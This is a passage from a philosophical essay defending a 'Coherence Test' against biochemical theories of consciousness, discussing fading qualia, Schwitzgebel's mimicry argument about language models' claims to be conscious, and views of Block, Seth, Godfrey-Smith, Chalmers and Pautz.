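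Mogensen replies differently, allowing that conscious beings generally know their own experiences. He supposes that Dave's experience is a certain pattern of activity across his whole brain. The half-silicon Joe has the same pattern, but it is unclear whether it still counts as brain activity. Similarly, if someone replaced a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time, there might be no fact halfway through about whether it was still a bronze statue, but it would still depict Aristotle.

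On this view, Joe never has a faded experience. It is indeterminate whether he has exactly Dave's vivid experience, and he definitely has no other experience. So nobody is both definitely conscious and badly mistaken about what his experience is like.

Suppose, for example, that "brain" is vague, so that we could reasonably require a brain to be at least 40 per cent neurons, at least 60 per cent, or anything in between. Someone with 70 per cent of his neurons left definitely has a brain, and someone with 30 per cent definitely doesn't. If Joe has 55 per cent left, he has a brain under any requirement from 40 to 55 per cent, which is three quarters of the range. On one theory of vagueness, the statement that Joe has a brain is then true to a fairly high degree. Each further replacement lowers that degree very slightly, and no single replacement is the point at which he definitely stops having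 a brain.

Some philosophers reject this theory and think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. If they're right, a single replacement would end Dave's experience. Mogensen argues that this wouldn't be so strange. If you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, eventually the pencil leaves no sentence on the page. The sentences get fainter, but the socks they describe are just as bright in the last sentence as in the first. Similarly, the physical basis of an experience might gradually weaken while the scene the experience presents stays vivid to the end.

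Mogensen's reply is weaker if the surgeons replace the neurons less evenly. Suppose they first replace only those that handle visual information. One might expect Joe to lose his visual experience, keep his auditory experience and still insist that he can see. We would then again have a conscious being who seriously misunderstands his own experience. To avoid this, Mogensen has to say that the parts of the brain's overall pattern are conscious only because they belong to the whole, so Joe's auditory experience can't continue while his visual experience disappears.

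That assumption, a kind of holism, is controversial. Chalmers accepts a version of it, so he would struggle to object. But Block favours a theory on which activity in one region of the brain can be conscious by itself, so he can't easily use Mogensen's reply. His theory gives him a different reply, because if local activity can be conscious without being available for report, people may often be unable to say what they experience. Mogensen also needs consciousness to have borderline cases, which many philosophers deny. He answers that anyone who takes consciousness to be a form of brain activity has good reason to expect borderline cases, since what counts as brain activity is vague.

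I think Mogensen shows that a biochemical theorist can consistently resist the fading-qualia argument. His reply means that a critic who relies on that argument has to defend views about introspection, vagueness and the unity of experience, but it doesn't make the biochemical theory more likely to be true.

The Coherence Test avoids these disputes because it uses only the first result of the replacements, that the claims to be conscious continue. Mogensen grants for the sake of argument that Robot will fail to register that it is not conscious and will assert that it is. If the fading-qualia argument succeeded, it would be enough to reject a biochemical theory without the Coherence Test. The test still applies if the argument fails in the way Mogensen describes, because Dave and Robot then make the same claim for the same functional reasons, but only Dave is right.

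### The same words from different causes

So far the examples have involved people and their functional duplicates, whose claims have matching causes. The main mistake in applying the test is to assume that all consciousness-claims have matching causes. An actor groans "my tooth aches" because the line is in the script. His words match Carla's, as do the last few steps in the throat that produce them, but the earlier causes are quite different.

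A more important case is a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing. If "jelly" usually follows "peanut butter and" in that writing, the model learns to produce "jelly". People often write that they are conscious, in pain or puzzled by their own minds, so a model may produce "I am conscious" because people do, without any process like the one that leads Carla to say it.

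Schwitzgebel has developed an argument about such cases, partly with Jeremy Pober. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) describes mimicry as involving a model (the thing copied), a mimic and a receiver. The monarch butterfly is toxic, and its wing pattern warns birds away. The viceroy butterfly has a similar pattern because birds that avoid monarchs will then avoid it too. More generally, the mimic has an easily observed feature because it resembles a feature of the model, and because the receiver treats that feature as a sign of something further.

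Mimicry in this sense is narrower than imitation. If you copy someone's steps across a stream to keep your feet dry, you are not a mimic, since you aren't trying to affect an observer. A child who hears an adult call an object a "blicket" and repeats the word isn't a mimic either, because the best explanation of what she says is that she has learned what the object is. But a doll that says "hello" is a mimic, because its makers wanted it to sound like a person greeting you.

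Schwitzgebel argues that once we know something is a mimic, we can't make the usual inference from the feature we observe to the one it normally indicates. A bird that knew about viceroys could not tell from the wing pattern alone that the butterfly in front of it was toxic. The viceroy might still be toxic, but the bird would need other evidence. Human speech is normally good evidence of consciousness and understanding. But early language models such as GPT-3 learned to produce text that resembled human speech and that people would interpret as meaningful, so the models' words do not justify the same conclusion.

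The mimicry argument undercuts the evidence, as the stuck fuel gauge did, and Schwitzgebel says explicitly that it doesn't show that a language model is not conscious. The argument also applies less directly to newer systems. After the first stage of training, developers reward models for answers that people approve of, or that are correct by some external standard. Schwitzgebel thinks imitation of human text is still the best explanation of why their answers sound human. He contrasts them with AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and was rewarded for winning, not for resembling a human player. If future systems learn to speak mainly by succeeding at tasks in the world, the mimicry argument will no longer apply to them.

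The first consequence for the Coherence Test is that a chatbot is not a real-life Silas. Silas matches Carla in every state that leads to her claim, while a chatbot may match her only in what it says. So a critic of biochemical theories can't use chatbots to prove that we would still claim to be conscious if we weren't. Proving that requires holding functional organisation fixed, and a chatbot's differs enormously from Carla's.

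A defender of biochemical theories might apply the mimicry argument to Silas instead, since his makers copied Carla. But they copied the internal causes of her speech as well as its sound, so his words have the same functional explanation as hers. Even if we count him as a mimic, it follows only that we can't infer from his words that he is conscious, and the Coherence Test doesn't rely on that inference.

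The test requires a connection between consciousness and *our* claims to be conscious, so it would be equally wrong to conclude that chatbots are conscious because they make the same claims. A language model could be conscious for reasons unrelated to what it writes. If it then wrote "I am conscious" only because its training text contained such sentences, it would be right by luck. On the ion theory, Carla is also right by luck, but the model's luck would come from how it learned to speak, not from a theory of consciousness.

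Developers could look for the cause of a machine's claim to be conscious by changing one thing at a time. If the claim disappears when they remove talk of consciousness from the training text, but stays the same when they alter the states it supposedly describes, imitation is the more likely cause. If it changes along with those states, the machine may be reporting on something inside it. For theories of consciousness, Thorat and Chopra recommend a related approach of building systems that follow a proposed design, intervening on them and revising the design. Finding that a machine's claim changes with one of its states would show that the claim depends on that state, but not that the state is conscious. Chalmers notes that a program by Muehlhauser and Shlegeris mirrors some human reports, although most people would deny that anything so simple is conscious, and he advises caution about using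 such reports to test machines for consciousness.

Imitation also plays a part in human claims. Carla learned the word "ache" from other people, and a philosophy student may say that there is "something it is like" to see red because a lecturer said so. But Carla's report is connected with her condition, because it changes when her condition does. If the dentist numbs her jaw, she stops saying that the tooth aches, though she still knows the word. It is harder to find a similar check for the claim that "consciousness can't be physical". Chalmers considers whether people have such intuitions because Descartes has influenced us all too much, or because certain English phrases have misled us. He suspects that the main causes are in how minds represent themselves, but he says that researchers have done little to find out how widely people share these intuitions. Someone applying the Coherence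 Test can therefore rely more on a report of toothache than on a philosophical opinion about consciousness, which the speaker may have got from a book.

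## Deciding whether a biochemical property is functional

Once we know roughly what makes Carla say that her tooth aches, we can ask whether B, the property that a biochemical theory requires, helps to produce the claim, and whether anything else could play the same role. Showing that B plays a role doesn't show that only B could play it, though people easily infer this. A car stops when you drain its petrol, which shows that the petrol was helping to move it, but an electric motor could turn the same wheels.

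This creates a dilemma for the biochemical theorist. If removing B would change what Carla says, then B helps produce her claims, and a substitute that played the same role would preserve them. If the theorist agrees that Carla would still be conscious with the substitute, his theory is about that role, so it was already a functional theory. If he thinks she would not be conscious, his theory implies that she would go on reporting experiences she no longer had, and it faces the Coherence Test. It also faces the test if removing B without replacing it would leave her claims unchanged.

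We can apply this to the ion theory by replacing the sodium in Carla's brain with lithium. Without sodium, her neurons would normally stop firing and she would stop talking. But in the laboratory, nerve fibres can carry impulses for a while with lithium instead, because lithium ions pass through the same channels. A real brain couldn't run on lithium for long, since cells are bad at pumping it back out, but if Carla's could, she would still say that her tooth ached. If the theorist counts her as conscious, sodium mattered only because it carried charge into the cell. If he doesn't, he has to say that she is complaining of a toothache she can't feel.

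His only other option at this step is to deny that anything else could play the same role as B. That isn't plausible for a particular ion, but it is a serious reply for some broader properties.

### How much detail counts

Whether a substitute does the same work as the original depends on how finely we describe that work. Lithium can replace sodium if the work is only to carry an impulse in the short term, but not if it includes being easy to pump out of the cell afterwards.

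*From cacophony to hierarchy* distinguishes five levels at which one can describe what a system does. For Carla in the dentist's chair, they would be roughly these:

1. Behavioural: she winces and says that it hurts when the drill touches her tooth.
2. Computational: her brain takes in a signal, classifies it as pain and selects words.
3. Intrinsic causal-structural: groups of cells act directly on one another, many of them at the same time.
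4. Organismic: these processes help to keep a living body in working order.
5. Organism–environment: Carla and her surroundings keep affecting each other, as when she raises a hand and the dentist stops drilling.

All five levels concern what things do, so a property can be functional at any of them. A computer might match Carla at the computational level but not at the causal-structural level if a single processor carried out, one after another, the steps that her cells perform at the same time. Calling Silas her functional duplicate therefore means little unless the level is specified.

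Even the word "computational" is ambiguous. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to consciousness in digital computers, notes that it may refer to what a system computes or to the algorithm it uses. For example, two children who both find that 12 times 15 is 180 compute the same thing, but they use different algorithms if one adds twelve fifteens and the other adds 120 and 60.

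Whether we judge a system to be conscious can depend on which level we think matters for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* gives illustrative probabilities that current language models are conscious, ranging from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. Much of the difference comes from the choice of level. The paper uses these figures to show how sensitive the answer is to assumptions, not as an established range.

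For the Coherence Test, the critic should use the least detailed description of Carla's inner workings that is enough to determine which consciousness-claims she would make in which circumstances. Nobody can give that description yet, but it would include the signals from her tooth and leave out the colour of her neurons. Neuroscience would have to establish whether it also includes the rhythm of her brain waves or the state of her metabolism. Even so, this rule stops either side from changing the level of detail halfway through the argument.

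### Schwitzgebel's two flavours

Schwitzgebel's two "flavors" of biological naturalism help to sort the theories that people hold. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, he defines them by "broad-brush" features, which we can observe from outside or which belong to coarse-grained mental mechanisms. His examples include having a long-term memory, combining words flexibly into sentences, and finding the edges of an object in a camera image. According to Flavor One, ordinary computers lack some broad-brush feature that consciousness needs. According to Flavor Two, they could have every such feature and still not be conscious.

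Saying that one is conscious is a broad-brush ability. Flavor Two therefore implies that a being could make this claim, and have the coarse mental organisation behind it, without being conscious, so the Coherence Test applies to it. Flavor One can avoid the test, provided that our claims to be conscious depend on the ability computers lack. If the missing ability were catching a ball, for example, a machine might have everything behind our claims except consciousness, and the test would apply.

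Schwitzgebel reaches a similar dilemma without mentioning claims in particular. He argues that if consciousness has an important psychological role, Flavor Two "collapses into Flavor One", because a system without consciousness would lack an important ability. He adds that most of the leading scientific candidates for what consciousness requires, such as sharing information widely across a system or monitoring one's own states, look like things a computer could do in principle. A defender of Flavor One therefore has to find some other ability that computers can't match.

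### Causal powers and electrochemical signals

Searle held that brains have causal powers that produce consciousness, and that anything else that produced it would need equivalent powers. He did not single out a particular chemical, but he thought the mind was as likely as photosynthesis or lactation to depend on its particular biochemistry. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth describes Searle's original position as the view that conscious states are higher-level properties of lower-level neurobiological states and can't be reduced to those states.

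Searle cited the fact that brains produce consciousness, and his Chinese room argument. In that argument, a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Searle concluded that running the right program is not enough for a mind. Even if he was right, the argument doesn't show which biological property a program lacks.

A causal power is a power to bring something about, but whether Searle's notion of "causal powers" is functional depends on what the powers include. If they include everything that leads Carla to say her tooth aches, a system with equivalent powers would make the same claims, and Searle would count it as conscious. But he also thought that the power to produce consciousness could disappear while the causes of speech remained. He imagined doctors gradually replacing a patient's failing brain with silicon chips. In one outcome he thought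 possible, the patient goes blind and wants to cry out that he can't see, but hears his own voice say, beyond his control, that he sees a red object. The patient's horror has no effect on the chips, which go on producing the usual sentences. The Coherence Test poses a very clear challenge to a theory that allows this.

Block has a more definite candidate, the continual conversion between electrical and chemical signals in the brain. In a January 2026 podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he called this "just a speculation" and gave even odds on whether consciousness goes with computations or with the mechanisms beneath them. As Block understands it, Seth thinks that the material matters, whereas Block thinks that the mechanism does, so neurons that ran on different ions might work just as well. Carroll compared this to an abacus, and Block agreed. Whether the abacus was iron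 or wood wouldn't matter, but the difference between an abacus and an electronic calculator might.

Block would therefore accept that a brain that ran on lithium could be conscious. The hard case for him is a purely electronic Silas. If this Silas made Carla's claims for the same functional reasons but felt nothing, Block's view would face the Coherence Test.

Block's evolutionary evidence doesn't settle which side of the dilemma he is on. It concerns comb jellies, sea animals that at one stage of life have an almost entirely electrical nervous system. Block regards this arrangement as an evolutionary dead end, whereas animals with electrochemical nervous systems gave rise to much more complex species, including us. He adds that the evidence about the earliest animals is in flux. But if chemical signals helped animals to become complex, they did so because they were useful. In *Nervous Systems,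 Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) suggests that a mixture might be useful because purely chemical signalling might be too slow for a complex animal, while a purely electrical system might be fast but have trouble rewiring itself through experience. Godfrey-Smith says he can see why the mixture would be a sensible design, but not yet why it would help to explain conscious experience.

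According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, Block himself has looked for particular benefits of chemistry. He considers learning, which in living brains requires chemical synapses, the junctions where one neuron releases a chemical onto another. He also considers inhibition, in which one neuron makes another less likely to fire, but concedes that electrical synapses can do that too. If chemistry matters because it does these jobs, anything that did them equally well should be able to replace it.

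Another of Block's remarks to Carroll fits badly with a purely biochemical theory. Block thought that if an AI trained only on text with no first-person talk developed a first-person point of view anyway, this would be some indication that its very different mechanisms supported experience. On the ion theory it would be no indication, because the right organisation would produce the talk whatever the mechanism. Block's suggestion makes sense only if there is some connection between having experiences and talking as if one had them, which is what the Coherence Test requires.

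### Brain rhythms and staying alive

Godfrey-Smith's own candidate is the large-scale electrical activity of the brain, such as the rhythms that scalp electrodes pick up. These rhythms are partly distinct from the impulses that neurons send one another, because they depend more on ion movements too weak to set off an impulse.

Some of his evidence comes from fruit flies. In early experiments, Bruno van Swinderen and a colleague moved a shape through a fly's field of view and recorded a brain rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second that seemed to accompany attention. Rewards affected the rhythm, and it was much weaker when the fly was in a sleep-like state. In a later experiment, flies saw a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. Flies usually prefer large objects, and their brain activity mostly matched the large one's flicker. The researchers then used light to activate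 a reward circuit in the flies' brains, so that the flies associated the small object with reward. The flies became more likely to attend to the small object, and its flicker became synchronized with the faster rhythm of their brains.

This is good evidence that the rhythms accompany attention, and weaker evidence that they help cause it. The step from attention to experience is weaker still, because a fly can't say what it experiences. Godfrey-Smith supports that step by appealing to what experience is like. Carla feels the ache, the chair and her bad mood at once, as parts of a single state, and a brain-wide pattern that every sense can disturb would help explain this. Block has objected that electric lights expose us to flicker all the time, so if the rhythms mattered so much, the flicker should affect our experience more obviously. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question.

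If the rhythms guide attention, they affect reports, since people mostly report what they attend to. The theory is then functional, though the function isn't computation. Godfrey-Smith accepts much of what this implies. He thinks an artificial system with similar patterns might be conscious, perhaps without being alive or sharing our materials. This fits Schwitzgebel's suggestion that one might read Godfrey-Smith as holding Flavor One. But Godfrey-Smith also requires the system to have the patterns, not merely model them. A computer that calculated how Carla's rhythms would affect her neurons, and sent out the same signals, would make the same claims as Carla without having her rhythms. If Godfrey-Smith denied that this computer was conscious, his view would face the Coherence Test too.

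Seth ties consciousness to a still broader property, being alive, though he allows that life doesn't have to be carbon-based. Unlike a car factory, which makes cars rather than itself, a living cell continually rebuilds its own components and maintains its own boundary. Biologists call this process autopoiesis.

Seth's case for the importance of life starts from perception. On his account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its predictions, and we perceive its best guess about what is causing the signals. When the predictions concern the inside of the body, their main purpose is to keep conditions there within safe limits, and we experience them as moods and emotions. Neurons maintain themselves in a similar way. Seth cites Chintaluri and Vogels, who found that some neural impulses protect the neurons that fire them from a build-up of damaging chemicals. So he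 sees no clear boundary between the processes that matter for experience and the living material that carries them out.

Much of this affects what people report. For example, Carla says she is queasy partly because of how her brain is regulating her body. If metabolism matters for that reason, Seth's theory is also functional. Seth discusses "non-computational functionalism", the view that the mind depends on functions that are not computations, and thinks it fits well with approaches he finds promising.

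But Seth also separates consciousness from intelligence, which he takes to be about what a system can do. A sufficiently accurate simulation might therefore be intelligent without being alive. Talking about experiences is also something a system can do, so the simulation might do that too. If it did so for the same functional reasons as Carla, and Seth denied that it was conscious, his theory would face the Coherence Test. A reader who commented on Schwitzgebel's essay had related difficulty placing Seth. The reader thought Seth seemed closer to Flavor One, because he thinks silicon wouldn't maintain itself as we do, but that he hadn't exactly said why this would be psychologically relevant.

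Seth points out that nothing gets wet in a computer that forecasts the weather, but a calculator really does add numbers. The dispute is over whether consciousness is more like weather or addition. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* accepts that a simulated bodily process differs physically from a real one, but notes that it may still perform a similar function. The physical difference alone therefore doesn't show that consciousness requires biology.

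### What an anaesthetic shows

General anaesthesia can look like direct proof that chemistry matters, because a chemical change ends both an experience and the person's claims about it. When an anaesthetist injects Carla with propofol, within about a minute she stops talking about her tooth and, as far as anyone can tell, stops feeling it.

Propofol attaches to the proteins on neurons' surfaces that respond to GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical, and strengthens their effect. More chloride ions flow into the neurons, which makes them less likely to fire. Brain regions then stop exchanging signals normally.

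The drug therefore changes the chemistry, which in turn changes what the neurons do. As with the imagined drug that stops B, both theories predict that the injection will end the experience and the claim, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the chemistry.

To tell the theories apart, we would have to separate the chemistry from its effects. Suppose Silas has a switch that makes his silicon parts harder to set off, in the same pattern as propofol does in Carla. When the switch is on, he will fall silent as she does, although he has received no drug. The two sides disagree about whether he had any experience to lose, but his silence shows that the loss of the claim depends on the signals and not on propofol.

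Ketamine mainly blocks receptors for an excitatory chemical, and xenon is a gas that hardly reacts with anything, yet both can make a patient unresponsive. Such different substances are more likely to share an effect on brain activity than a chemical property. But all anaesthetics act on living brains, so a defender of a biochemical theory can still say that the activity has to take place in living tissue.

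In a similar exchange under *Does consciousness require biology?*, a commenter argued that neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, might play a key role in consciousness, since psychedelic drugs with similar structures can dramatically alter perception. The blog's author replied that the drugs change how likely the next neurons are to fire, and asked why another mechanism with the same effects would not work just as well.

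Anaesthesia also shows why one should check whether a drug affects the patient's judgment that she is conscious, and not just her ability to report it. Surgeons often need a patient's muscles to be slack, so the anaesthetist gives a separate drug that paralyses them. If the patient has had too little anaesthetic, she may be awake, in pain and unable to say so. Some researchers have checked for this by using a tight cuff to keep the paralysing drug out of one forearm and then asking the patient to squeeze a hand. Because the paralysing drug stops an awake patient from saying she is conscious but not from judging that she is, it would be a mistake to conclude that whatever the drug blocks is part of what produces her consciousness or that judgment.

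### Could a duplicate exist?

A defender's best reply is that only living tissue could do what Carla's brain does. If so, nothing like Silas could exist under our laws of nature. Premise 3, that B can vary while function stays fixed, is then false, and the argument fails.

Seth and Godfrey-Smith both draw on the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that evolution has left the brain's functions closely entangled with its materials. One of her examples is nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes freely through cell membranes, so it isn't confined to the connections between neurons. A silicon replacement would need to detect it in an enormous number of places. The impulses that Chintaluri and Vogels studied are another example, because each one both carries a signal and protects the cell.

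Even electronics can become entangled in this way. Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure chips for various tasks. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their parts were relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on room temperature, which Thompson tried to overcome by evolving his circuits in fridges set to different temperatures. A copy made from only the wiring diagram of such a chip might not work.

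Godfrey-Smith objects more generally that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate doesn't really make sense. If a part in Silas takes a millisecond longer than the matching neuron in Carla, the two systems do slightly different things. The difference exists even if we think it doesn't matter, so functional similarity comes in degrees. Chalmers has replied that neurons are noisy and never do exactly the same thing twice, so a replacement only has to stay within the range of things the original might have done. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change as they work, and that small differences between the two systems will accumulate over time.

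This matters a lot for the fading-qualia argument, which requires Joe to work exactly as Dave does. The Coherence Test requires a much looser match. If Silas answers the dentist a few milliseconds late, or after ten years has different tastes in music from Carla, he will still say that his tooth aches when it is damaged. Carla's own brain varies more than that. Its chemistry changes when she drinks two cups of coffee or runs a fever, and will have changed a lot by the time she is eighty, but she will still say that she is conscious.

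Cao's examples are also better evidence that a duplicate would be hard to build than that the laws of nature forbid one. A critic should keep these two claims separate, just as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* separates reasons to think digital consciousness improbable from reasons to think it impossible. Premise 3 doesn't require anyone to be able to build Silas, and the duplicate doesn't have to be a digital computer. For the ion theory, a brain with slightly different ions would be enough.

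Seth thinks it's no use to "just imagine" a silicon duplicate when there are good reasons to believe that our laws of nature don't allow one. How good those reasons are may depend on how broad B is. It is hard to believe that nothing could ever replace a single kind of ion. It is easier to believe that nothing else could do everything a living cell does, but a theory that requires all of that is no longer about a particular low-level biochemical property.

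Researchers could also gather evidence using measures, described by Seth, of whether knowing a system's fine details improves predictions of its large-scale behaviour. Engineers design computers so that it doesn't, which is why you can predict what a working calculator will display without knowing anything about its atoms. If someone could predict Carla's claims from the signals between her neurons, and learning about the chemistry inside the neurons never improved the predictions, premise 3 would look more plausible. If learning about the chemistry kept improving the predictions, the description that Silas has to match would need to include more of what the chemistry does.

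Suppose the defender is right that only living tissue could perform the function. The reasons given for this all concern what living tissue does: it lets nitric oxide spread, protects itself from damage, and changes as it works. On this reasoning, consciousness needs biology because only biology can perform the function. This is the tethered functionalism that Saad describes. It differs from a theory on which the chemistry matters in its own right, and the Coherence Test does not challenge it.

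A defender can also say that chemistry and function always go together, but that the chemistry, not the function, makes Carla conscious. This position is consistent, and the argument from premise 3 can't refute it if neither chemistry nor function can occur without the other. But the impossibility of duplicates would then give the defender no reason to prefer his theory to the functional one, since both theories would imply that the same possible beings are conscious.

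### When the dilemma is unfair

A biochemical theorist may object that whatever property he picks, the critic will find some effect it has, call that effect a function, and conclude that the theory is functionalist.

The complaint is justified against some critics. *Does consciousness require biology?* argues that anything that realizes a role probably fills a lower-level causal role itself, so the disagreement may really be about which level of function is crucial. Any physical property that has effects fills a causal role if the role is described in enough detail. But if the description is so detailed that a duplicate would need Carla's kinds of molecules, functionalism no longer disagrees with the biochemical theory.

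A function need not be a computation, so Block's observation that the brain's processes stop being computational at some lower level doesn't show that the properties at that level are not functional. *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* mentions Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which can throw water balloons and cook turkeys. A functionalist may think such abilities matter to having a mind, although throwing a balloon involves more than calculating where it will land. Digestion is also a function, even though it needs particular kinds of chemicals.

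The dilemma is fair if the critic fixes the grain by looking at the claims, before he knows which property the theorist will choose. In that case, not every causal difference counts as functional. The currents in Carla's brain produce a faint magnetic field outside her head, which a sensitive scanner can detect. Silas's wiring might produce a different field. Carla's field has effects, at least on scanners, but we have no reason to think she would say anything different if someone cancelled it out. A theory that tied consciousness to this outer field would face the Coherence Test.

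The critic has to accept the results of his own rule. If the least detailed description that settles Carla's claims mentions how fast nitric oxide spreads, then Silas needs something that spreads in the same way, and a machine without it is not a counterexample to any theory.

Seth and Godfrey-Smith could accept that their theories are functional in this sense and keep their doubts about computer consciousness, since present computers may well lack the functions they care about. But they would have to give up the idea that a being could match us in everything that leads us to say we are conscious and still feel nothing because it was made of the wrong material.

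## The reply that the biochemistry itself causes the claims

A biochemical theorist can accept that Silas could exist, say everything Carla says and feel nothing, yet still deny that Carla's claims are true by accident. On this view, her toothache is a particular biochemical state, P, rather than something extra that accompanies the chemistry of her brain. P sets off the events that end with her saying "my tooth aches". Since the toothache is P, the toothache sets off those events.

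The last step is simple logic. If Cicero denounced Catiline, and Cicero was Tully, then Tully denounced Catiline. In the same way, on this theory, Carla says that her tooth aches because it does, and it is hard to imagine a closer connection between the ache and her claim.

The reply leaves premise 1 unchallenged but rejects another assumption the critic needs, namely that B plays no part in producing our own claims. Chalmers calls views of this kind "realizationism" because they hold that consciousness realizes the processes behind our reports. He says the approach may work for biological theories and considers it the most promising one for anyone who thinks consciousness is real.

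Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, gave an early version of the reply. He was answering Shoemaker, who had argued that if a functional duplicate could lack qualia, then the felt quality of our own pain would make no difference to what the pain causes. Block's example is a computer that uses fluid to compute. The fluid affects how this machine works, even though an electronic machine could have the same functional organisation without any fluid. Some mousetraps work without springs, but the spring still matters in a trap that has one. Block contrasts the fluid with the colour of the wires inside a sealed computer, which makes no difference to how it works. Someone who thinks that duplicates could lack qualia can say that qualia, like the fluid, make a difference in the systems that have them.

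Block also separates two things Shoemaker might have meant. On the strong reading, Carla's pain could lose its felt quality and keep all its effects. On the weak reading, some other state, without the felt quality, could have the same effects. The possibility of Silas establishes only the weak reading. Block thinks that anyone who says we couldn't know about a quality replaceable in this weak sense is just assuming that he is wrong.

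### Whether functions cause anything

The defender can also argue that the objection applies to functionalism instead. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Evidencing Biological Naturalism*, reports that Block sees the whole debate as being about whether the computational role or the material realizer determines consciousness. The causal exclusion argument, whose best-known version was developed by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, implies that realizers do all the causing. If it is right, the functionalist's theory is the one that disconnects our claims from our experiences.

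The reply starts from the ordinary thought that if a ball hit a window hard enough to break it, we don't look for a second cause unless two balls happened to hit at once. Given the rest of Carla's body, P is enough to make her complain. But she also has the functional property of being in some state or other that tooth damage brings about and that leads to complaints. This property isn't P, because Silas has it too, so there are two candidates for the cause of her complaint. It would be strange if every report of pain had two separate sufficient causes, like a window that two balls always hit together, so the reply concludes that the functional property causes nothing.

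A functionalist who identifies Carla's toothache with the functional property would then have to say that her toothache never makes her complain. The biochemical theorist would not have to say this, because on that theory her toothache is P.

Some functionalists, such as David Lewis, avoid this attack. Lewis held that pain is whatever state fills the role of pain, so Carla's pain is P and Silas's pain is a silicon state. On his view, pain causes complaints in both of them in the same way the biochemical theorist says it does in Carla.

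The attack may also prove too much, because the same reasoning would imply that chemistry causes nothing. The movement of ions through a membrane is itself realized by smaller particles, which are enough to produce whatever the ions produce. The defender may answer that the chemical state in Carla's brain is nothing over and above its particles. But a functionalist can say much the same about her functional organisation, which on any given occasion is nothing over and above its organised parts.

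The functionalist's main answer is to ask which differences matter to the effect. Suppose someone burns a slice of rye bread and a smoke alarm goes off. Smoke from white bread would also have set it off, and without smoke it would have stayed silent. So it is better to say that the smoke set off the alarm than that the rye smoke did. The philosopher Stephen Yablo calls a cause "proportional" to its effect when it includes everything required for the effect and nothing more. The same test applies to Carla's complaint. She says the same thing if we replace the chemistry and keep the organisation, but not if we keep all the chemicals and scramble the connections between her neurons. So what she says depends on the organisation, and on the chemistry only because it supplies the organisation.

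The two sides partly mean different things by "cause". The defender means whatever physically produces the effect, which in Carla's brain is chemical, while the functionalist means whatever the effect depends on. Premise 1 requires only the functionalist's sense, so if someone insists that only realizers cause anything, the critic can replace "cause" with "determine" and keep the argument.

### A true report can still be lucky

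Even if P causes Carla's claim, the claim may still be true only by luck. Imagine a kitchen scale with the words "love letter" painted at the 20-gram mark. Its owner puts a love letter on it that happens to weigh 20 grams, and the pointer moves to "love letter". The reading is correct, and a love letter caused it. But a gas bill of the same weight would have caused the same reading, because the scale responds only to weight.

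In the same way, P shares some features with the matching state in Silas, such as being set off by damage and leading to complaints. According to the theory, P also has a chemical feature that makes it conscious and that Silas's state lacks. Carla's claim depends on the shared features. On this view, her toothache causes her claim, but the chemical feature that makes it a toothache doesn't affect what she says.

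Silas could also make the identity reply, saying that his toothache is identical with a silicon state, Q, and that Q causes his complaint. His reasoning has the same form as Carla's. If the ion theory is true, he is wrong and she is right, but neither could tell from the reply itself who is right. The reply shows that our claims are connected with consciousness if our realizer is the conscious one, but it gives us no reason to expect that it is.

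A defender may say this standard is too strict. Your belief that there is a table in front of you isn't true only by luck just because a hallucination could have produced it, and nobody has yet built a Silas to make human claims to be conscious unreliable.

Chalmers thinks consciousness is a harder case than tables because the structure of our mental processes seems to explain our intuitions almost completely, and that explanation could hold without consciousness. This makes consciousness look like "a fortunate and optional extra".

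Another difference is that you can check whether you are hallucinating a table by trying to put a cup on it, and whether the scale is holding a gas bill by opening the envelope, but no similar check would reveal which of Carla and Silas was conscious. Finding carbon in one and silicon in the other wouldn't reveal it. Any check that relied on what they say, do or notice about themselves would have the same result in both, because all of this depends on the organisation they share.

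### Pautz's two questions

The identity reply can also be used against Chalmers's coincidence argument for illusionism, which starts from an explanation of our intuitions that is independent of consciousness. An identity theorist can say that the explanation is not independent in the way the argument requires, because the processes that produce our intuitions are conscious states, even if the explanation doesn't mention consciousness.

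Chalmers accepts that this may remove the coincidence, but it still seems lucky to him that consciousness realizes these processes when something else could have done so. He mentions that one could go further and hold that only consciousness could play the role. On a strong version of the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch's view, certain causal powers are conscious by nature, so nothing could have them without being conscious. A biochemical theorist who adopted such a view would have to give up the claim that Silas is possible. Pautz doubts that the view can be right in any case, since something unconscious could conceivably have realized the same processes.

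Pautz asks what it means to call the match between our claims and our consciousness lucky, and why luck would count against a theory. He also asks whether the match is lucky just because the processes behind the claims could have occurred without consciousness.

On the first question, he suggests a test that the philosopher Roger White proposed in 2005. By this test, a fact is lucky if it makes your favoured explanation less probable and some alternative more probable. For example, a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row about once in a thousand tries, so seeing this happen makes it more probable that the coin has two heads. Any particular mixed sequence of ten heads and tails is just as improbable with a fair coin, but it isn't lucky in this sense because it doesn't support a rival explanation.

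Pautz answers no to the second question. His counter-example is the carbon-based identity theory, on which silicon systems have "ersatz-experiences". He compares it with the Twin Earth thought experiment, in which the lakes contain a liquid that behaves like water but has a different composition. That possibility doesn't make it a miracle that our own lakes contain water.

He thinks that a serious problem of coincidence arises only with three further assumptions: experiences are distinct from all physical and functional states, they give us reasons by their nature, and the physical world is causally closed. Suppose that eating an orange causes a brain state that makes you eat more, while eating rotten meat causes one that makes you stop. If the experiences are distinct from these brain states, the laws of nature could have paired them the other way round. Oranges would then taste like rotten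 flesh, but we would still eat them eagerly and say that they were delicious. Somebody who accepts all three assumptions has to explain why experience and behaviour fit together so well. An identity theorist rejects the first two, so he doesn't have two separate things whose fit needs explaining.

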